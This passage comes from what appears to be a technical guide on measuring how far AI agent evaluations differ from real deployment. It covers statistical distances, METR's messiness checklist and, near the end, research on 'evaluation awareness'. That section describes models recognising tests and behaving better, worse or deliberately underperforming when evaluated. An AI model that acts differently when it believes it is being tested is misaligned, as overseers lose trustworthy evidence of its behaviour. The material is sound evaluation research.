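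The choice of kernel strongly affects the MMD. A common kernel is exp(−(x − y)² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close two items must be to count as similar. With the task types numbered 1 to 4, the MMD for deployment A is 0.28 when σ is 1, 0.18 when σ is 3, and 0.06 when σ is 10. Many analysts set σ to the median distance between pairs of items. This is a sensible default, but the kernel may still miss differences that matter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MMD as effective for data with many dimensions but says it needs an appropriate kernel.

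The Fréchet distance needs no kernel because it uses only the sample mean and covariance of each set of embeddings. It equals ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½), where μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For data on a single scale, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. With the types at 1 to 4, the means are 2.5 and 1.9 and the standard deviations are 1.12 and 0.94, so the distance is 0.39. The user's main choice is the embedding. Developers of image generators have long used embeddings from an image classifier.

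### The classifier test

The classifier test introduced earlier can use text, code and ordinary features together. In the running example, the classifier is given only the task type. Its best strategy is to label short, tidy tasks "deployment" and long, messy ones "evaluation", and to label the rest at random. It is then right for 70% of deployment tasks and 50% of evaluation tasks, or 60% overall. In general, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + total variation) when both settings supply the same number of examples.

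Analysts often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that the classifier gives a random deployment task a higher "deployment" score than a random evaluation task, with ties counting as half. For deployment A it is 0.65. A third version, the proxy A-distance, comes from research on adapting models to new kinds of data. It equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate, and ranges from 0 to 2. With an error rate of 40% it is 0.4, twice the total variation.

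To estimate any of these, the evaluator trains the classifier on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training examples. With 200 tasks from each setting held out, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is clearly above chance. With 25 from each, the standard error is about 7 points and the same result could easily be luck. The test data should also contain equal numbers of tasks from each setting if the measure is accuracy. With 2,000 benchmark tasks and 400 tickets, a classifier that always answers "evaluation" is right 83% of the time, although its AUC is still 0.5, the same as chance.

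The user has to choose the classifier and its inputs. Apart from sampling error, a real classifier can't do better than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on total variation. A low score may mean the settings are similar or the classifier is weak.

### Effective sample size and Tipton's index

Evaluators who reweight test results to match a deployment lose precision because they rely more on some results than others. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted results that would give the same precision. Its formula is (Σ wⱼ)² / Σ wⱼ², where wⱼ is the weight of test result j. Each result's weight is qᵢ / pᵢ for its task type, so the four types have weights of 1.8, 1, 1 and 0.2. With 400 test results, the effective sample size is 400 / 1.32 = 303, or 76% of the total. Standard errors grow by about 15% if results vary equally within each type.

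The 1.32 is one plus the chi-square divergence of 0.32, so the effective sample size also measures shift. Swapping the evaluation and deployment mixes changes the result. If the evaluation had deployment A's mix and the deployment had equal shares, the effective sample size would be only 53%, because the few long, messy test tasks would each have a weight of 5.

When there are too many features for simple categories, the user can estimate the weights with the classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of tasks from each setting and gives a test task a probability c of being from deployment, that task's weight is c / (1 − c). Evaluators sometimes cap the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size but leaves part of the difference uncorrected.

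Education researchers have a similar problem when they test a teaching programme in a few dozen schools and officials want to know whether the result applies to a whole state. *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?* (Tipton, 2014) proposed a generalizability index for comparing the schools in a trial to a population. In *The Generalizer*, a workshop on a free tool that computes the index, Tipton (2021) uses the example of a mathematics programme tested in 73 Texas schools and asks how similar those schools are to schools across the United States.

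The analyst first fits a logistic regression that uses features such as school size and poverty to predict whether a school is in the trial. This turns each school's features into one number. The analyst then sorts these numbers into bins and computes Σ √(pᵢ · qᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of trial schools and population schools in bin i. The result is 1 if the shares match and 0 if they don't overlap. The main choice is which features to include, and Tipton recommends those that might explain why the programme works better in some schools than in others.

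Tipton gives two cut-offs. Above 0.90, the trial is as similar to the population as a random sample of the same size would be. Below 0.50, nobody should generalise from the trial to that population. In between, researchers need to reweight the results.

These ranges can be misleading, as one of Tipton's own examples shows. The population is 20% urban, 30% rural, 40% suburban and 10% town schools, and a sample of 40 has 20 urban, 2 rural, 8 suburban and 10 town schools. Tipton calculates that reweighting makes the standard error 64% larger, which reduces the effective sample size to about 15 schools. Yet the index is 0.88, just below the upper cut-off. Another sample has no rural schools, so Tipton notes that reweighting is impossible, but its index is 0.83, in the range where the advice is to reweight. An evaluator should therefore check for empty categories and compute the effective sample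 size separately.

Deployment A has an index of 0.947, which is above 0.90, but its PSI of 0.44 is far above 0.25. The index rule would let an evaluator apply the test results directly, while the PSI rule would suggest rebuilding the model. The conflict is partly due to sample size. A random sample of 400 tasks from deployment A's mix would typically have an index of about 0.999, so chance is unlikely to explain 0.947. Trials in schools are much smaller. *Implications of Small Samples for Generalization* (Tipton, Hallberg and colleagues, 2017) examined samples of 10 to 70 sites and found that even random ones can differ greatly from the population by chance, and that many similarity statistics depend on the sample size and the number of features. The 0.90 cut-off may be reasonable for 40 schools, but it is too lenient for 400 tasks.

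### How estimates go wrong

Small samples usually make two settings look more different than they are. Random errors in the shares don't cancel, because the formulas count overestimates and underestimates alike as differences. Even if a company's tickets had exactly the same mix as the evaluation, a sample of 400 would have an average total variation from the evaluation of about 0.035. With 50 tickets, the average would be about 0.10, half the value for deployment A.

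Extra categories also add noise. If the evaluator divided the 400 tickets into 40 equally common types instead of four, total variation would average about 0.12 without any shift. Fewer categories reduce the noise but can remove part of the real difference. Suppose the evaluator of deployment A records only whether tasks are short or long. The short share rises from 50% to 70%, so total variation is still 0.20, but the change in bins alone lowers the PSI from 0.44 to 0.17, which moves it from "rebuild" to "investigate". Evaluators should fix the bins using the evaluation data before they look at the deployment data, and use the same bins for every comparison.

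The problem gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. IQSS's *Assessing quality*, a guide to comparing groups in causal studies, describes a statistic that adds up differences across a histogram of all features at once. With ten yes-or-no features, that histogram has 1,024 cells, and 400 tickets would leave most of them empty. Wasserstein distance needs no bins, but the error in estimating it from n examples in d dimensions typically shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d), so halving the error in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data.

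Embeddings have far more than ten dimensions. The pathology study mentioned earlier used 512, so the covariance matrix for the Fréchet distance has 131,328 separate entries, which an evaluator can't estimate reliably from 400 tickets. Fernández-Narro and colleagues deal with this problem by reducing the data to two or three dimensions before estimating densities. They accept that this may lose some variation because they want plots that people can read. If the lost dimensions contain the shift, the distance will miss it. Dolin and colleagues warn that tests on high-dimensional data need larger samples and can have little power to detect a change.

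A distance between embeddings measures only the differences that the embedding model represents. A model trained to group texts by subject may give nearly the same embedding to a clear bug report and a confusing one about the same bug. Many models also cut off long inputs, so a difference on the tenth page of a specification would have no effect. The scale of the embeddings is also arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by 10 multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 10 and the Fréchet distance by 100, although the texts are the same. Evaluators can therefore compare two deployments only if they use the same embedding model for both. Repeating the calculation with a second model is worthwhile, because a ranking of deployments that changes with the model isn't safe to use.

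### A baseline from repeated splits of the evaluation

Evaluators can measure the noise by comparing the evaluation to itself. They split the evaluation data at random into two parts, compute the distance between them, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. These are the distances that the chosen measure, bins, embedding and sample size produce when there is no shift. The real comparison should use samples of the same size as the splits. METR's suite of about 230 tasks, for instance, would give two halves of about 115, so the evaluator should draw that many deployment tasks at a time and compare them to half of the suite.

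If the measure uses categories and the evaluation's shares are known exactly, the evaluator can simulate the baseline. In the procedure du Pisanie and colleagues describe, the evaluator draws as many imaginary cases from those shares as there are real cases, computes the score, repeats this many times, and finds the value that only 5% of the simulated scores exceed. For the PSI with four equal types and 400 tickets, this value is about 0.02, so chance does not plausibly explain a score of 0.44.

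A score above the baseline may still be too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which the share of men among 100,000 bank customers changes from 50% to 50.5%. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real, but they expect most practitioners to ignore it.

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* divides the scores for new hospitals by a baseline. The baseline is the average score when 20 batches of 5,000 images from the original hospitals were each compared to the full set of 33,560. MMD and Wasserstein distance were about 25 times the baseline. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the original data vary in each direction, was about 130 times the baseline at one new hospital and 270 times at the other. The classifier's AUC was only twice the baseline.

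These multiples are not comparable between measures. AUC is about 0.5 without any shift and can't exceed 1, so it can at most double. In the running example with 400 tickets, deployment A's total variation is about 6 times its baseline, while its PSI is about 59 times its baseline. The multiple also grows with the sample size. With 100 tickets, the PSI would be only about 15 times its baseline. The multiple shows how easily an evaluator can detect a shift, not how large the shift is, so a report should include the raw score, the baseline and the number of cases.

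Random splits can also make the baseline too low. The pathology batches were drawn from the reference images, so each batch overlapped with the reference. Each batch also mixed images from all the original hospitals, so two batches probably differ less than two hospitals do. For a coding benchmark, the evaluator can make a second baseline by holding out one code repository at a time and comparing it to the others. If a company's tickets are no further from the benchmark than the held-out repositories are from the rest, the shift is within the range that the evaluation already covers, at least on the recorded features.

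### Choosing a measure

For deployment A, total variation and the effective sample size are enough, because there are only four categories and 400 tickets. Total variation measures how much of the mix has changed, and the effective sample size shows how much precision the evaluator would lose by correcting for that change.

| Measure | Deployment A | Suitable data | Suitable purpose | Main choice |
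|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | Categories with enough cases in each | Explaining the size of a change in mix | Categories |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.184 nats | Categories that all occur in the evaluation | Finding deployment tasks that are rare in the evaluation | Direction |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.051 nats | Categories, even if some are empty on one side | Comparing many settings on a bounded scale | Base; square root or not |
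| PSI | 0.44 | Categories or binned numbers | Monitoring one feature over time | Bins and cut-offs |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.6 steps | One numerical feature, such as task length | Stating a shift in real units | Scale |
| MMD | 0.28 (σ = 1) | Embeddings or many features | Testing whether two samples differ | Kernel |
| Fréchet distance | 0.39 | Embeddings, with far more cases than dimensions | Comparing several deployments using one embedding | Embedding model |
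| Classifier test | 60% accuracy, AUC 0.65 | Text, code and mixed features | Finding out what separates the settings | Classifier and inputs |
| Effective sample size | 76% | Deployments within the support of P | Deciding whether reweighting is worthwhile | How to estimate weights |
| Tipton's index | 0.947 | Several features of trial sites | Comparing a trial to several populations | Features |

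## Scoring tasks against a checklist of real-world features

The distances in the previous section all need a sample of deployment tasks. An evaluator who has only a description of the work can use a checklist total instead. Subtracting the evaluation's average total from the intended deployment's average gives a shift score, which is positive when the deployment has more of the listed features.

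Kwa and colleagues built METR's messiness score to study how far results on METR's tasks apply to less orderly work.

### Choosing and defining the features

Kwa and colleagues required each feature to be a way in which real tasks might be systematically harder than their test tasks, and to be likely to affect how well agents do. The second requirement excludes differences, such as file format, that may have no effect on success. Some features match problems the researchers had seen in transcripts. For example, agents told where to find the documentation for an interface typically guessed the commands first and opened the documentation only after an error.

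The final list has 16 yes-or-no factors. Kwa and colleagues give them without groups, but they are easier to compare when sorted by subject.

| Subject | Factors |
|---|---|
| Origin of the task | Comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; has an unusual constraint or property that causes much of the difficulty |
| Room for error | Depends on a limited resource that the agent can't replenish; hard to return to the starting state; early irreversible mistakes are likely |
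| Surroundings | Environment changes even if the agent does nothing; hard to tell the agent's effects from other causes; opponents exploit weak play; needs coordination in real time |
| Judging success | Scoring is not fully automatic; hidden details of the scoring affect what the agent should do; a result can meet the stated conditions and still be useless; no way to check the answer during the task |
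| Demands on the agent | Must seek information it couldn't know in advance; must modify itself or build a new tool; must improve its own general performance |

Short labels like these leave too much to the labeller's judgment, so each factor has a longer definition. For irreversible mistakes, the labeller imagines someone at the 20th percentile of people who know the field but not this particular task. The answer is yes if this person has more than a 20% chance of making a mistake, in the first half of their working time, that permanently lowers the score they can reach. These details make it less likely that one labeller imagines a careless beginner and another an expert, but labellers still have to guess a probability that nobody has measured.

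One factor covers results that meet the stated conditions but are useless. A task gets the point only if an agent has an obvious way to satisfy the instructions without serving the task's purpose, and the scoring checks for this. For example, an agent told to train a good small model to a stated accuracy could produce one that takes a minute to generate each word fragment. The scoring condition makes sense for predicting test results, because a requirement that nobody checks can't lower a score. An evaluator who applies the factor to real work has to decide who the scorer is, since users may notice a useless result that an automated test would pass.

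The list doesn't cover every important difference. In its January note, METR treats messiness and the need for prior context as separate ways its benchmarks differ from the real world. A bug that only a long-serving maintainer could fix quickly might therefore score zero for messiness. Staff at the company in the running example already mark tickets that depend on knowledge of the code base, so the company would have good reason to add the need for prior context as a seventeenth item.

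Other items may be irrelevant to a particular deployment; few software tickets, for example, require an agent to improve its own general performance. Kwa and colleagues say the factors capture differences from "hard" real-world tasks, so a routine deployment can easily be less messy than the evaluation.

### Labelling the tasks

Two METR contractors and one researcher labelled the tasks. Fully labelling the 104 longer tasks takes 1,664 separate judgements, but Kwa and colleagues give no figure for how often the labellers agreed.

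Even a modest error rate affects the totals. Suppose each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and a task has 3 of the 16 features. On average, the labellers will miss 0.3 of those 3 and wrongly add 1.3 of the other 13, for an expected total of 4.0. The total for a single task will also vary by about 1.2 points from one labelling to the next. These errors make tidy tasks look messier and very messy tasks look tidier.

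To check whether the labels depend on who assigns them, two people can label the same tasks independently. The evaluator should compare their answers for each feature, because both may give a task a total of 4 without choosing any of the same features. Percentage agreement can be misleadingly high when a feature is rare. Suppose each labeller finds a changing environment in 10 of 100 tasks, but only five of those tasks are the same. They agree on 90% of the tasks, but if they had answered at random at the same rates, they would have agreed on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An evaluator who gets a value like this should rewrite the definition and label the tasks again, or drop the feature.

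Language models can label far more tasks than people can, but their agreement with people varies. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates test questions on demands such as types of knowledge, using a written rubric with three example questions for every level. Five people settled on levels through a structured consensus process. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at an average of 0.86, on an index where 1 is full agreement.

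*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) had less success with five-point ratings of imagined accidents involving workplace agents. When a second language model re-rated 370 scenarios, the two models rarely gave the same score. The first model's average rating for rarity was 1.28, while the workers' average was 3.00. The model rated all 8,356 scenarios and the workers only 450, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The study of test questions may have had better agreement partly because it included example tasks for each answer, though the two studies also rated different things.

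Labellers shouldn't know how agents performed. Someone who has seen every model fail a task may be more inclined to call it messy, and the messiness score would then correlate with failure partly because the failures influenced the score. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which changes the environments of command-line agents, takes a similar precaution. The language model that judges how realistic each change is isn't given the reference solutions, tests or grading material, and it has to give evidence before each score.

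### Separating messiness from task length

Kwa and colleagues scored 97 tasks from HCAST and the seven tasks in RE-Bench. HCAST consists of varied software work that takes people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15, depending on the details.

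Long tasks are harder for agents even when they are tidy, so comparing messy tasks with tidy ones would mix the effects of length and messiness. To separate them, Kwa and colleagues used the excess success rate, which is how much better or worse agents do on a task than its length predicts. The prediction comes from the curve used for the time horizon, which gives a model's predicted success rate at each task length. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, its predicted success rate on a two-hour task is 50%. If it succeeds in two of eight attempts, its observed rate is 25% and its excess success rate is 25 − 50 = −25 percentage points. The researchers plotted each task's excess success rate against its messiness score and fitted a straight line.

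On HCAST tasks, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower than length alone would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that remained after accounting for length (R² = 0.251, a correlation of about −0.5), so two tasks with the same length and messiness could still differ greatly in difficulty.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kwa and colleagues divide the difference by the predicted rate. A fall from 50% to 25% and a fall from 10% to 5% then both count as −50%. This version gives far more weight to small differences on hard tasks, and the figure of 8.1 points doesn't apply to it. With it, they found an average correlation of 0.38 between one model's excess success and another's. Models therefore tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, which suggests that something besides length, possibly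 messiness, makes those tasks easy or hard for all of them.

In the running example, suppose tidy tasks have a messiness score of 2 and messy ones a score of 6. We can use the average success rate at each task length in the evaluation as the prediction, instead of fitting a curve.

| Task type | Messiness | Observed success | Predicted from length | Excess success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tidy | 2 | 90% | 75% | +15 points |
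| Short, messy | 6 | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| Long, tidy | 2 | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| Long, messy | 6 | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

The average excess is +17.5 points for tidy tasks and −17.5 for messy ones. A messiness score 4 points higher therefore goes with a success rate 35 percentage points lower, or 8.75 per point of messiness. Average messiness is 4.0 in the evaluation and 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 6 = 3.2 in deployment A, so the shift score is −0.8 and the expected gain in success is 0.8 × 8.75 = 7 points. The rise in short tasks from 50% to 70% adds 0.20 × (75 − 30) = 9 points, for the total gap of 16 points calculated at the start. The checklist accounts for less than half of that gap because task length isn't one of its features.

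### How the construction affects the result

Kwa and colleagues point out that the straight line is only an approximation. A research paper would score 5.8 to 11.8 points above the average task, so the line implies a success rate 47 to 96 percentage points lower. Most agents' success rates couldn't fall that far without going below zero. The slope also depends on the models included, because a model that already fails nearly every task can't do much worse on the messy ones.

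Adding up the factors weights them equally. A task gets one point if it changes while the agent works and one point if a person has to grade it, though there is little reason to expect these features to be equally harmful. A total of 3 can also come from any of 560 combinations of factors.

Overlap between factors also gives some features extra weight. The definition of a limited resource gives the example of a permanent guess counter that reduces the agent's score. This counter also makes the task hard to reset and may make an early irreversible mistake likely. A single design choice could therefore add three points, for which the line predicts a success rate about 24 percentage points lower. Similarly, a task that requires an agent to improve itself will nearly always require it to modify itself or create data for doing so. An evaluator can check how often tasks with one feature also have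 another, and should probably count two features as one if they almost always occur together.

Messier tasks in METR's set also tend to be longer, and very few short tasks have high messiness scores, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Kwa and colleagues predicted success from length first, so their length curve already includes any effect of messiness that is correlated with length. In a simple linear model, this makes the slope for messiness 1 − r² times what it would be in a regression that included both variables, where r is the correlation between messiness and length. If r were 0.5, a slope of 8.1 would become 10.8 in the joint regression. Fitting both together removes this bias, but the estimate would still depend heavily on the few short, messy tasks.

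In *Against the METR graph*, a well-known criticism of METR, Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He calls this half the most realistic and argues that its results should have been METR's main finding. But that half contains more long tasks, so the low figure reflects length as well as messiness. On messier tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, so they must have reached at least 40%. Only one of the 16 factors is about whether a task comes from real work, so a high total doesn't necessarily make a task typical of what software engineers do. Witkin is right, though, that METR's ordinary tasks are unusually orderly, as METR acknowledges.

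Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their list is "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models", because they chose factors that they thought would affect agents and expected all of them to make tasks harder. They would therefore expect the resulting score to have a stronger relationship with failure than a fair measure of messiness would. They expect corrections based on the score to work less well for models released long before or after the analysis. The newest models in their data came out in the first half of 2025, so the figure of 8.1 points shouldn't be used to adjust the results of today's agents without new measurements.

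A checklist that contains only difficulties leaves out features that make real work easier, such as a colleague who can answer questions or a chance to revise after feedback, so these can't offset the difficulties in the score. A factor can also have the opposite of its expected effect on a given model. When METR scrambled the file names in one task, o1 did better.

Random labelling errors add noise to the messiness scores, which flattens the slope and counteracts the bias from the selection of factors. The published figures don't show which bias is larger, so the 8.1 points are best read as evidence that messiness mattered for those models, though how much is uncertain.

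### Choosing the weights

Experts can set weights before anyone has tested an agent. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of software that helps people make industrial decisions, uses a formula for task complexity that Wood proposed in 1986. One part counts the pieces of information needed for each action, and the other counts dependencies between actions. The study gives dependencies double weight, as Wood suggested. Its three tasks score 3, 9 and 31, and they would rank in the same order with equal weights (3, 8 and 25). In a pilot, the hardest task had ten times the complexity score of the easiest, but its median time was only about four times as long. The score ranks the tasks correctly by time, but the ratio between two scores doesn't measure how much longer one task takes than another.

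The people who do the work can also supply the weights. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses workers' ratings of 44 tasks, from 0 (not important at all to their job) to 1 (essential). It interprets the average total of 25.9 as equivalent to 25.9 essential tasks. For a coding agent, maintainers could rate how much trouble each messy feature causes on their project.

If METR's labellers had given double weight to irreversible mistakes, a task with that feature and two others would score 4 instead of 3. Weighting could make the score track real difficulty more closely, or it could just reflect the beliefs of the experts who chose the weights. Several experts should therefore choose weights separately, and the evaluator should recompute the shift score with each set. If deployment scores as messier than the evaluation under one expert's weights and less messy under another's, the evaluator can't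 claim to know the direction of the shift.

Regression takes the weights from agents' results. Instead of using one total, the evaluator predicts excess success from all 16 factors at once:

excess success = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Here each x is 1 if the task has the feature and 0 otherwise, a is the expected excess for a task with none of the features, and each w is the change in expected excess associated with one feature when the others stay the same. If a guess counter always gives a task the same three features, regression can't identify which of them causes the harm, but it can estimate their combined effect, which avoids counting that effect three times.

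Estimating 16 weights from 97 HCAST tasks would leave only about six tasks for each weight. Many tasks are variations on one another, so they provide less information than 97 independent tasks would. Witkin counts 46 families of related tasks in METR's set. The weight for a feature that occurs in only two tasks would depend almost entirely on those two, and a feature that occurs in none would get no weight, even if it were common in deployment. The evaluator can check the weights on families left out of the regression to see whether they predict results on new tasks. The evaluator can also add a penalty that pulls all the weights towards a common value unless the data strongly support a difference. METR warns in its January note that the data are insufficient for some analyses of subsets, and estimating 16 weights would be at least as demanding.

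Regression also makes the score depend on which models were tested. The score estimates how much success those models lose, so the evaluator has to refit it as models change. A simple count describes the tasks and stays the same when a better model comes out. Fixed weights are therefore better for a forecaster who wants to compare tasks over several years, but a company choosing an agent this month might prefer regression if it had several hundred varied test tasks.

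### How other evaluators combine their ratings

Few of the realism and complexity ratings published in 2025 and 2026 use a simple total. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) classifies a task as complex if it meets at least three of four yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the goal is ambiguous and whether the work needs advanced knowledge. This cut-off is easy to apply, but tasks that meet none of the criteria and tasks that meet two both count as simple.

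Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a checklist to filter tasks for *SaaS-Bench*, a benchmark of work in business software. Experts rate each text-only task from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including professional depth and whether later steps depend on earlier ones. They also flag three faults, one of which is a description so detailed that the details become the main difficulty. Tasks with results that a program can check get the highest rating for verifiability, because Shi and colleagues want tasks that make a good test. METR, which wants to know how far a test is from untidy work, instead adds a point for messiness when scoring is not fully automatic. An evaluator who used the *SaaS-Bench* ratings to measure realism would have to reverse or remove the verifiability item.

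The Agentic Benchmark Checklist rates whole benchmarks. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) summarises it as 10 items on whether success on a task requires the ability in question, 20 on whether the scoring recognises success correctly, and 13 on reporting. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) scores each part separately by averaging its applicable items, so good reporting can't make up for faulty scoring. Of the ten benchmarks in that study, seven had problems with their tasks, seven had problems with their scoring, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

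Some evaluators keep every rating separate. *When Successful Strategies Fail* gives each change to an environment one score for whether it could plausibly happen and another for how faithfully the test reproduces it. If the scores were added, a common fault with a crude simulation, which calls for better engineering, would have a similar total to a bizarre fault with a perfect simulation, which calls for a different test. *GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, reports difficulty and representativeness separately, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Representativeness averages 4.43 across the full set, and at least half of the tasks have the top rating, which leaves little room to distinguish between them.

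*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses direct comparisons instead of a checklist. A judge compares a real coding session with an attempt to recreate it, and the score is the share of comparisons that the recreation wins. The study uses 50 real sessions and shows each pair in both orders, for 100 judgements per model. Both sessions start from the same request, so the score measures the realism of the environment, not of the task. The method needs real sessions, so it can't replace a checklist before deployment.

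| Source | What the ratings cover | How they are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 16 yes-or-no features of a task | Sum with equal weights |
| *AI and jobs* | 4 yes-or-no criteria for a task | "Complex" if at least 3 apply |
| Shi and colleagues | 6 qualities of a task and 3 faults | Filter for unsuitable tasks |
| *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* | 43 items about a benchmark | Three separate averages |
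| *When Successful Strategies Fail* | Plausibility and fidelity of a change | Two separate scores |
| *GDPval* | Difficulty, representativeness and quality of a task | Separate averages |
| *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* | Recreated and real sessions | Share of comparisons won |

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also reports its features separately instead of adding them up, and checks whether they cause the failures. The benchmark has 108 long computer tasks with ten possible tags, such as conflicting information or an environment that changes during the task. Each task has 2.7 tags on average. The paper notes that a failure on a tagged task doesn't show that the tagged feature was responsible, because the agent may have failed before reaching it.

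For three models, they therefore labelled what happened with each feature in each attempt. "Handled" means the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, "blocked" means it reached the difficulty and failed because of it, and "untested" means it failed for another reason, never got that far or took a shortcut. METR's regression can't make this distinction because it relates a task's features only to its final result. An evaluator with transcripts could weight each feature by the share of attempts it blocked among those that reached it. If 20 attempts reached a changing environment and it blocked 15 of them, the weight would be 0.75, regardless of how many other attempts failed earlier in the task.

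## Measuring whether a model can tell a test from real use

A checklist relies on people to decide which features separate real work from a test. An evaluator can also use the AI model under test to make the distinction. The evaluator gives the model transcripts (records of the messages, commands and results in a session) and has it classify each as evaluation or deployment. This is the classifier test with the model as the classifier, so the model's AUC is a shift score. A simpler score is the rate of stated suspicion, the share of sessions in which the model's output mentions, unprompted, that the session may be a test.

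Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness" and worry that it distorts test results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. A model may behave better than usual because it recognizes a test, behave worse because it expects no real consequences, or deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities. The AUC doesn't show the direction of the distortion, so an evaluator can't use it to predict which of these to expect.

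### Asking the model directly

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell a test from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, the study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they chose from a pool of 28 based on cost and how well the questions worked with GPT-4.1.

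Li and colleagues keep this format. After each transcript, the model answers up to five closed questions, such as whether the main purpose was to get a useful result or to evaluate the model. If four of five answers indicate an evaluation, the transcript scores 0.8. The evaluator then computes the AUC from these scores. A question that mentions evaluation may raise the scores of all transcripts. A uniform increase doesn't change their ranking, so the AUC stays the same, but the AUC does change if the question mainly raises the scores of ambiguous deployment transcripts.

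Across 12 models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older models. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or other later models, so current models may score higher than 0.89.

The mix of transcripts also affects these values. In Li and colleagues' collection, chats make up 315 of the 413 evaluation transcripts and 188 of the 333 deployment transcripts, and the rest are agent sessions. A judge that labelled every chat "evaluation" and every agent session "deployment" would have an AUC of about 0.60 without recognising any sign of testing. The deployment transcripts come from public sources, including coding sessions that users published, and Li and colleagues consider them unlikely to match any company's real traffic.

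The AUC also depends on which questions the model is asked. Li and colleagues searched for the best set of up to five questions for each model, from a list of 20. With 21,699 possible sets and only about 130 transcripts to choose with, some sets would look good by luck. They therefore checked the method on other transcripts, and found that using a fixed set of questions could lower a model's AUC by up to 0.08. When asked about the motivation behind GDPval transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to measure performance, but when asked about their origin, it usually classified the same transcripts as evaluations. Both answers are reasonable, because GDPval tasks ask for useful professional work and come from a benchmark.

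Writing style can also raise or lower the score. When six models judged deployment transcripts from one another, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like deployment. Which model produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If the evaluation transcripts come from one company's model and the deployment transcripts from another's, the AUC partly measures the difference in style. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the same family as the model under test.

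They treat the result as an upper limit on awareness because a model that can't identify tests when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test, and that the questions bring out its full ability.

### Separating the task from its environment

A model can recognise a test from the task or from the environment. A request to change another AI's values may look suspicious even in real use, while an implausible command result suggests a simulation. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to separate these causes. They collected sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model summarise the task in each. They ran the same tasks in a simulator built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays the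 user and invents the results of commands. Because the tasks matched, the real and simulated sessions differed mainly in their environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced all the real sessions, so simulated sessions with other models also differed in the agent's style.

When shown one real and one simulated session, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most of the Claude models in the comparison did worse than chance. A result below 50% can still be evidence of a detectable difference, because a judge that is consistently wrong is distinguishing the sessions but mislabeling them. For the same reason, an AUC of 0.35 is as far from chance as one of 0.65.

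Souly and colleagues also simulated scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research. All the models they compared rated these as more test-like than the real sessions, often because of the high stakes. A better simulator can't remove that cue. Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by the task would do little harm if deployment contained the same mix of tasks, because the model would be about as suspicious there. But they doubt that anyone currently deploys models on such high-stakes tasks.

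### Tests built from production traffic

A company with a deployed model can build tests from users' real conversations with it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation after a randomly chosen user message. A new model then writes the next reply, so everything before that reply comes from real use.

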